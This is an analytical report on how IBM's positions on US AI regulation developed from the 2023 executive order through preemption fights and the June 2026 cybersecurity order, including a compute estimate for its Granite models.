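He did not mention the reporting duty, the part of the order that fits IBM's position least well. The omission looks deliberate, but it does not show that IBM opposed the duty. The general praise is not strong evidence of IBM's views either, since big federal contractors tend to welcome executive orders from either party. Krishna also applauded an order by President Trump in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (2026).

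Krishna discussed the reporting duty in an interview with CNBC that December. He thought any regulation of AI would be imperfect but supported making companies disclose their safety tests to the government, Gairola (2023) reported in *IBM CEO Says All AI Regulations, Even President Biden's Latest Executive Order*. According to Storyboard18's *Having safeguards is better than having no guardrails* (2023), he feared that officials might put the results in a public database and expose companies' "secret recipes", and he hoped to influence NIST or Commerce on confidentiality.

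The law already gave him much of what he wanted. The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets companies request confidential treatment for the information they submit. Officials then can't publish it unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. But confidentiality also prevents outside researchers from checking the test results companies submit.

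Krishna also told CNBC that Congress should make companies legally liable for their models, so that "if your models do bad things, you can get sued". This appears to conflict with Montgomery's rejection of private suits that June, unless Krishna meant suits by agencies. On its face, his remark is the strongest endorsement of liability by anyone at IBM in this period.

### How far IBM was from the threshold

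IBM gave up little by supporting the reporting duty, as a rough calculation shows. Training a language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Of the six operations per parameter for each token, two are used to produce the model's prediction and four are used to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

IBM's main Granite language model of 2023 had 13 billion parameters. IBM trained the first version on about 1 trillion tokens and extended this to about 2.5 trillion for the second.

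| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| Estimated operations | 7.8 × 10²² | 1.95 × 10²³ |
| How many times larger the threshold of 10²⁶ was | about 1,300 | about 500 |

IBM would have had to train a model of this size on nearly 1,300 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The second version did exceed 10²³ operations, but that lower threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, and IBM trained Granite on text and code. Granite's 13 billion parameters probably also fell short of "tens of billions".

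By most outside estimates, even GPT-4 fell short of the 10²⁶-operation reporting threshold, as IBM's models did, so in October 2023 the requirement applied mainly to future models. OpenAI and Google were building toward that scale, but IBM was not. TIME, introducing an interview with Krishna, placed IBM among the companies betting on lean, inexpensive models for specific tasks.

The estimate leaves out IBM's indirect exposure. Much of its AI business was helping other companies use models, and it sold watsonx, a platform for training and tuning them. *IBM was early to AI, then lost its way* (Plowden, 2023) reports that watsonx had brought in "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in bookings in the third quarter. The platform also offered open models from other developers, including Meta's Llama 2, so a rule that discouraged Meta from publishing weights could have hurt IBM even if IBM never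 trained a large model itself.

The calculation also doesn't show why IBM held its views. IBM had argued for regulating uses of AI since January 2020, almost four years before the threshold existed, so the threshold can't have prompted that position. IBM sold small models to businesses, so it had little to lose from leaving the technology itself unregulated and much to gain from cheap open models. But Krishna opposed licensing, which a purely self-interested IBM might have welcomed for its larger rivals.

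### The budget office's rules for agencies

On November 1, 2023, OMB published draft guidance that would require agencies to follow minimum practices, such as testing in real-world conditions, whenever their AI affected rights or safety. IBM has no known filing of its own in this proceeding, but BSA, a software trade association with close ties to IBM, commented.

According to Nextgov/FCW's *Experts warn that OMB’s AI guidance could slow federal adoption* (2023), BSA complained that the draft left it unclear which uses were high-risk and when the minimum practices applied. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, said that OMB was treating virtually all applications as high-risk. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, gave the example of the Postal Service, which uses AI to read handwritten ZIP codes. The draft would have let people opt out of AI in favor of human review,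 and honoring opt-outs there would mean hiring thousands of people to read digits. The nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology worried instead that officials would fail to recognize high-risk uses.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the final memorandum on March 28, 2024. Its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), published the same day, explained that OMB had responded to 208 submissions by adjusting the definitions and revising its lists of uses that agencies should presume to be high-risk. The new definition of rights-impacting AI covered systems whose output was a "principal basis" for a decision, whereas the draft had required only "a basis".

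OMB refused to make its lists exhaustive or to adopt tiers of high, limited and low risk like those in the European Union's AI Act, arguing that the same use can be dangerous in one agency and harmless in another. Its policy was close to what Montgomery had asked of Congress because it listed high-risk uses in advance. It was also tougher than IBM's 2020 paper, which named no penalty, because it required agencies to stop using AI that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement but had to publish a summary of each waiver and recertify it every year.

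Two other changes suited companies like IBM. Vendors had asked for forms they could complete once and use with every agency, and OMB promised to coordinate shared templates and testing information. OMB also told agencies to share custom-built AI code, including model weights, with the public unless an exception applied.

### NIST's guidance

The order required NIST to produce guidance on red-teaming and a generative AI companion to its risk framework. IBM filed comments on these assignments on February 1, 2024, according to NIST, which also lists comments from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

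The companion, which NIST published in July 2024, is voluntary, as IBM has generally preferred. But it goes beyond how AI is used, distinguishing risks that arise in the model, in a particular application, and across society or a whole market. One of its 12 risks is "homogenization", which includes the danger that many organizations will depend on the same model and repeat the same mistakes. Padilla had asked NIST in 2022 to leave such broad societal risks out of the original framework.

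### The argument over open weights

The order said that open weights bring large benefits to innovation but also serious security risks, because users can remove a model's safeguards. It gave NTIA, the Commerce agency that had studied AI audits, 270 days to consult the public and report. In the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement of the inquiry, NTIA administrator Alan Davidson said that the models' accessibility made them both useful and risky.

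NTIA received 362 comments. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, IBM urged the agency to preserve open innovation for the sake of safety, national competitiveness and transparency. Few large companies disagreed in public. Google, Microsoft and Meta stressed the benefits of openness, and EPIC, a privacy group that backs the Algorithmic Accountability Act, said open weights might allow more independent evaluation. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted the government to set risk categories and thresholds.

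In a later filing with the Trump administration, IBM (2025) argued that open models help small firms enter the market, and that companies should compete on how well they adapt and deploy AI, "not on how efficiently they can hoard". The competition argument is strong, since training a large model costs more than most firms can afford.

The argument that openness makes models safer is weaker. Openness lets outsiders find flaws, as it does with open-source software. But software becomes safer because users install the repaired version, and someone who wants to misuse a model will keep the old one. A company that runs a closed model can change it for everyone at once, or cut off anyone who misuses it.

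IBM's filing also cited work by RAND, a research organization, in which teams planned biological attacks with or without help from a language model. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. This result was useful evidence about the models of 2023, but it can't establish that much more capable models are safe to publish.

In July 2024, NTIA concluded that developers of dual-use models should remain free to publish their weights. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta had founded in December 2023, welcomed the finding. NTIA limited its conclusion to the evidence available at the time, and advised the government to keep monitoring the risks and prepare to restrict weights if the evidence changed. IBM got the result it wanted, but so did most of the industry, and nothing indicates that IBM's filing was decisive.

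IBM has held to this view. It later signed NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Rigsby reports in *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models* that the letter had 25 corporate signers and appeared as Chinese developers were closing in on the leading American systems.

### Commerce's reporting rule

In September 2024, after a pilot survey, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reporting duty permanent in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have to notify the bureau every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months, and then answer its questions. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* shows that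 the bureau loosened one threshold, covering the largest clusters only if their internal network ran faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the order.

The public had until October 11 to comment. IBM is not known to have commented on the proposal, which would have required nothing of a company training models of Granite's size. The bureau had not finished the rule when the new president took office.

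### Revocation

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under it and to undo whatever conflicted with his own policy. He also commissioned an AI Action Plan, for which the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) invited proposals that would keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. IBM's 2025 argument for open weights was part of its response to that invitation.

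Revoking an order does not automatically cancel the work that agencies have finished under it. NIST's companion for generative AI remained available, and NTIA's report still served as advice. The companies' voluntary commitments had never depended on the order. The reporting duty lapsed because it depended on the order and no final rule was in place. That January, Homeland Security also dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including those on the AI Safety and Security Board, which the order had created and on which Krishna sat.

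The rules for federal agencies lasted better than the rule for models. OMB replaced its memorandum in April 2025 and merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category, "high-impact" AI. Agencies must still test such systems before deployment, complete an impact assessment, and stop using any that do not meet the minimum practices unless they grant a waiver.

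## Federal preemption and frontier AI bills, 2025 to 2026

IBM wanted lighter rules for private companies than those federal agencies follow. In IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, dated February 28, 2025, Montgomery asked the Trump administration to work with Congress on a law that would preempt state AI laws. The law would make impact assessments voluntary and would not mandate third-party audits.

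NITRD, the federal office that gathered the comments, published 10,068 responses. The circulating copy of IBM's response is unofficial, but its main requests match the summaries in Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) and IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, so there is little reason to doubt that it is genuine.

### The February 2025 submission

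IBM wanted new rules only where existing statutes leave gaps, and gave transparency and documentation as examples. Companies might have to tell people when they are dealing with AI, disclose which datasets they used to train a model, and keep records of where the data came from. IBM also asked for separate duties for developers and deployers, and for official definitions of high-risk and prohibited uses, though it did not name any uses to prohibit.

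Little would change for the bank that scores car loans. Congress might require it to tell applicants about the AI, but the bank could decide whether to test the model for bias. IBM did want companies to be open about such self-testing, which might at least help outsiders notice a bank that had done none.

Whether a use is high-risk would depend on whether AI helps make a "consequential decision", which IBM defined as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on what a consumer receives or is denied. This definition is close to that of "critical decisions" in the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The Act lists areas such as credit, housing and employment, but IBM wrote only "specifically enumerated appropriate high-risk use cases" and did not list any. Congress would still have to write the list, which is the most contested part. The proposed wording also includes a reason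 for adopting it, to "reduce burden on companies", which suggests that IBM had not finished drafting it.

IBM wanted export controls on hardware but not on model weights or software. The government could, for instance, limit how many GPUs (the chips that train and run most large models) a target country could operate together in one data center or region. Officials can track chip shipments much more easily than copies of a file. IBM also argued that the United States gains influence when foreign developers build on American open models.

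Krishna was less keen on hardware controls when they affected IBM's sales. *IBM CEO Asks Trump To Reduce Chip Controls For Some Countries* (Roy, 2025) reports that at a White House event that December, he asked President Trump to ease restrictions on where IBM could send its chips, and Trump asked him for a list. Krishna's two requests are compatible if he meant only countries that pose little risk.

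### What changed between 2020 and 2025

| | 2020 paper | 2023 testimony and written answers | 2025 submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Providers and owners assess every system, in more detail if the risk is high | Required for high-risk uses | Voluntary for high-risk uses |
| Audits | Companies keep auditable records for high-risk uses | No request for outside audits | No mandatory third-party audits |
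| Preemption | Not mentioned | Yes, for state laws on similar concerns | Yes, as a near-term priority |
| Enforcement | No agency or penalty named; possible liability safe harbor | Expert agencies, no private right of action | Existing law first; no enforcer named for new rules |
| Foundation models | Not mentioned | No separate rules, but developers disclose training data and performance | No separate rules yet; disclosure of training data |

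IBM's position on impact assessments changed in substance. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) said that companies "should be required" to assess higher-risk uses. Under the 2025 proposal, a bank could skip that assessment without breaking the law. Montgomery also signed the 2025 letter, so the difference is not due to a change of spokesperson. IBM may have been adapting to its audience, because the new administration had asked how to avoid burdensome rules. The submission praises a "permissive regulatory regime" but does not explain why IBM dropped the requirement.

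IBM's call for preemption looks like a change of emphasis, since Montgomery had already requested it in June 2023. But IBM was now offering less in return. Its 2023 position combined preemption of some state laws with a federal requirement to assess risky systems, while its 2025 position would preempt state laws and give the public mainly disclosure.

The other changes are smaller. IBM opposed mandatory outside audits in 2025, a year after NTIA had recommended independent audits of high-risk systems. It had never asked for such audits, so this made an existing preference explicit. The submission doesn't mention private lawsuits, but that doesn't show that IBM had come to accept them. IBM softened slightly on foundation models. Montgomery had called it a "serious error" to regulate AI apart from its applications, but in the 2025 text IBM conceded that new approaches "may be warranted at some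 point".

Montgomery's 2023 testimony also contains a good argument against voluntary assessment. She told senators that a company unwilling to build proper internal safeguards "has no business in the marketplace". A voluntary system lets that company stay in business until someone proves it broke another law. A possible reply, also drawn from her testimony, is that customers will "vote with their wallets" against irresponsible firms. That may work on a software company whose bank clients fear lawsuits, but it does much less for a rejected borrower, who did not choose the model and may not know it exists.

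### Finance and existing regulators

IBM continued to argue that financial regulators already have the powers they need. David Cox, IBM Research's vice president for AI models, testified before a House Financial Services subcommittee on September 18, 2025. In *Testimony of Dr. David Cox* (Cox, 2025), he asked regulators to use their existing authority over particular applications. He said a model that summarizes companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission should face different rules from one that trades on its own.

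The distinction is sensible, but firms can connect the two systems. If an investment fund feeds the summaries into its trading program and the summarizer leaves out a pending lawsuit, the program may buy shares it should have sold. A regulator would need to examine the connected systems together, because the supposedly low-risk tool will have caused the loss.

In his proposal on transparency, Cox said that firms and regulators must be able to test a model's accuracy, find out which decisions it influenced, and know what safeguards surround it. These requirements would suit IBM, which publishes a good deal about how it trains its Granite models. Cox noted that a Stanford index ranks the models among the most open.

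Cox also told the subcommittee that specialized models can make credit and investment decisions in microseconds. No employee can review decisions at that speed, and IBM's 2020 paper treated the degree of automation as a factor in risk. Yet his recommendations do not mention impact assessments, even voluntary ones. He thought the most serious danger might be that the industry adopts AI too slowly.

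### The moratorium on state laws

Two months before Cox testified, Congress rejected the most sweeping attempt at preemption so far, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House had passed as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025 by 99 votes to 1, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, Krishna said that IBM wanted federal legislation and that he was "actually sorry" the moratorium had failed. Asked which federal rules he favored, he said that laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer finance could already be used against anyone who tried "to purposefully misuse AI".

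That answer leaves out accidental harm, such as disparate impact in lending, which laws against fraud do not cover. The moratorium also fell short of IBM's February request, in which Montgomery asked for a federal law that would preempt state laws and could include "reasonable guardrails". The moratorium would have blocked state regulation without setting any federal standard for AI. Krishna may have seen it as a first step toward a federal standard, but his regret suggests that he would have accepted preemption without one.

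Opponents of the moratorium included state attorneys general, civil rights advocates and some Republican senators, who argued that it would weaken consumer protection and intrude on state sovereignty. The National Conference of State Legislatures called it "a clear overreach" that put children's privacy and safety at risk, in a statement that appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Later that July, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed withholding federal AI funding from states with "burdensome" AI laws. Consumer Reports replied that states must be free to protect consumers while Congress fails to act.

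IBM argued for preemption in its February submission on the grounds that state bills, though often well-intentioned, use different definitions and impose conflicting duties. A company that sells loan-scoring software in 30 states might have to check 30 definitions of a high-risk system and prepare several kinds of assessment for one product. Large companies can absorb that cost more easily than small ones. Londono (2026) made a similar argument in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calling a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

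These costs are real and support having one federal rule, but a strict law would solve the problem of conflicting definitions as well as a weak one. The critics' argument is strongest when preemption comes first and federal protection comes later or never. Their worry is reasonable, because Congress has considered versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act since 2019 without passing any.

BSA (2026), the trade association to which IBM belongs, suggested as a compromise that when Congress sets a national approach to a specific AI issue, that approach should preempt state laws on the same issue. This resembles Montgomery's 2023 request to preempt laws "addressing similar concerns". Under BSA's principle, a moratorium without a federal standard would not have preempted any state laws. Krishna's position on the moratorium therefore went further than BSA's.

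### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order* (2025) explains that only Congress can make federal law that overrides state law, so the order had to work indirectly. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) describes the order's main tools as lawsuits and funding cuts.

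The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The law requires developers and deployers to take reasonable care, and courts will presume that a company did so if it took certain listed steps, such as assessments. BSA's *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation* presents this approach as better than strict liability, under which a company can owe damages even if it took every precaution.

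As the White House prepared the order, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that preemption would be a "massive blow" to state laws that protect children, workers and privacy, S&P Global (2025) reported. IBM has no known public statement on the order. The company's support for preemption by Congress does not show that it approved of using lawsuits and funding cuts instead.

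In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework that would preempt state laws on developers' liability and avoid creating a new rulemaking agency. IBM had long opposed such an agency. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework would also shield developers from lawsuits, which is hard to reconcile with Krishna's 2023 demand that AI companies be accountable and not immune.

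### State laws on frontier models

IBM openly opposed one state bill on frontier models (the most capable AI models), New York's RAISE Act, which set safety and transparency duties for their developers. According to PYMNTS, IBM and Meta argued that the bill would put unworkable burdens on small developers, and its sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, replied that it applied only to the very largest AI companies. The Verge's *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* reports that the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded, also called the bill "unworkable" in a June 2025 letter.

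Bores's reply answers the complaint about direct compliance costs, but IBM could still argue that small developers would suffer indirectly if the rules discouraged a company like Meta from publishing its model weights. Such laws have spread despite opposition. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A broad federal preemption law could override all three.

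IBM's opposition to special rules for models rests partly on old evidence. In its 2025 submission, IBM argued that nobody had clearly defined or demonstrated the risks of open weights. It also cited RAND's study of biological attacks as showing that leading models gave bad actors no advantage over simple Google searches. That overstates the result, because the study's failure to find a significant difference does not prove there was none.

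Later evaluations have been less reassuring because newer models are much better at answering expert-level biology questions and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. During 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each added stronger biological safeguards to some of their models because they could no longer rule out that those models would give novices meaningful help. These precautions weaken the case for IBM's reliance on the RAND study, although they don't show that anyone has used AI to make a biological weapon. The safeguards are also harder to maintain for open models.

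### The June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity

By May 2026 federal officials were examining models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for national security risks. Krishna told Fox Business that these reviews would serve everybody well if officials reached a judgment within "a few days or a few weeks", but not if the process became a "bloated bureaucracy". He called for a "Goldilocks" level of regulation, neither too much nor too little. He still described regulating AI according to its use as the norm, but he accepted government review of the models themselves, much as he had accepted the disclosure of safety tests in 2023.

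On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a review process, which works as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
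2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers can refuse to take part. The order also says that nothing in this process authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. A separate provision creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can find software vulnerabilities, prioritize them and distribute fixes. Other provisions are meant to give organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better access to cybersecurity tools.

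Trump had canceled an earlier version of the order more than a week before, saying it could hurt American competitiveness. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some of those involved wanted mandatory testing, but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, secured a voluntary framework and a shorter testing window.

IBM had several reasons to welcome the result. The order rules out using its review process as a licensing regime, which Krishna had opposed since 2023. Its tests are for advanced cyber capabilities, so they will probably not affect IBM's small models for businesses. In a statement that day, Krishna stressed the security of open-source software and mentioned IBM's push to improve it. IBM also has a commercial interest in that security because it owns Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses.

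In an Axios interview the next day, excerpted in CEOInterviews' transcript *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*, Krishna praised "light guardrails" that let the government step in when it has evidence that something may be too dangerous. But the order creates no power to block a model. If officials found a serious danger during the 30 days, they could warn the developer and try to persuade it to wait.

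In CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*, Krishna called the arrangement "not quite voluntary" because it is hard to refuse a president and because agencies could stop buying from a company that did not cooperate. This is plausible for IBM and other big federal contractors. It is less plausible for a developer that earns most of its money from private customers, and the order does not make federal contracts depend on taking part. Informal pressure could also be a problem for IBM if it became the target, because a company can read a legal requirement and challenge it in court but may struggle to challenge an agency's failure to offer it a contract.

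### Preemption in exchange for audits

Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would preempt certain state AI laws for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months.

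House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Going by its 2025 submission, IBM would welcome the preemption but oppose the audits, at least if third parties carried them out. But IBM is not among the four developers that Tech Times lists, so it could gain relief from state laws while its competitors underwent the audits.
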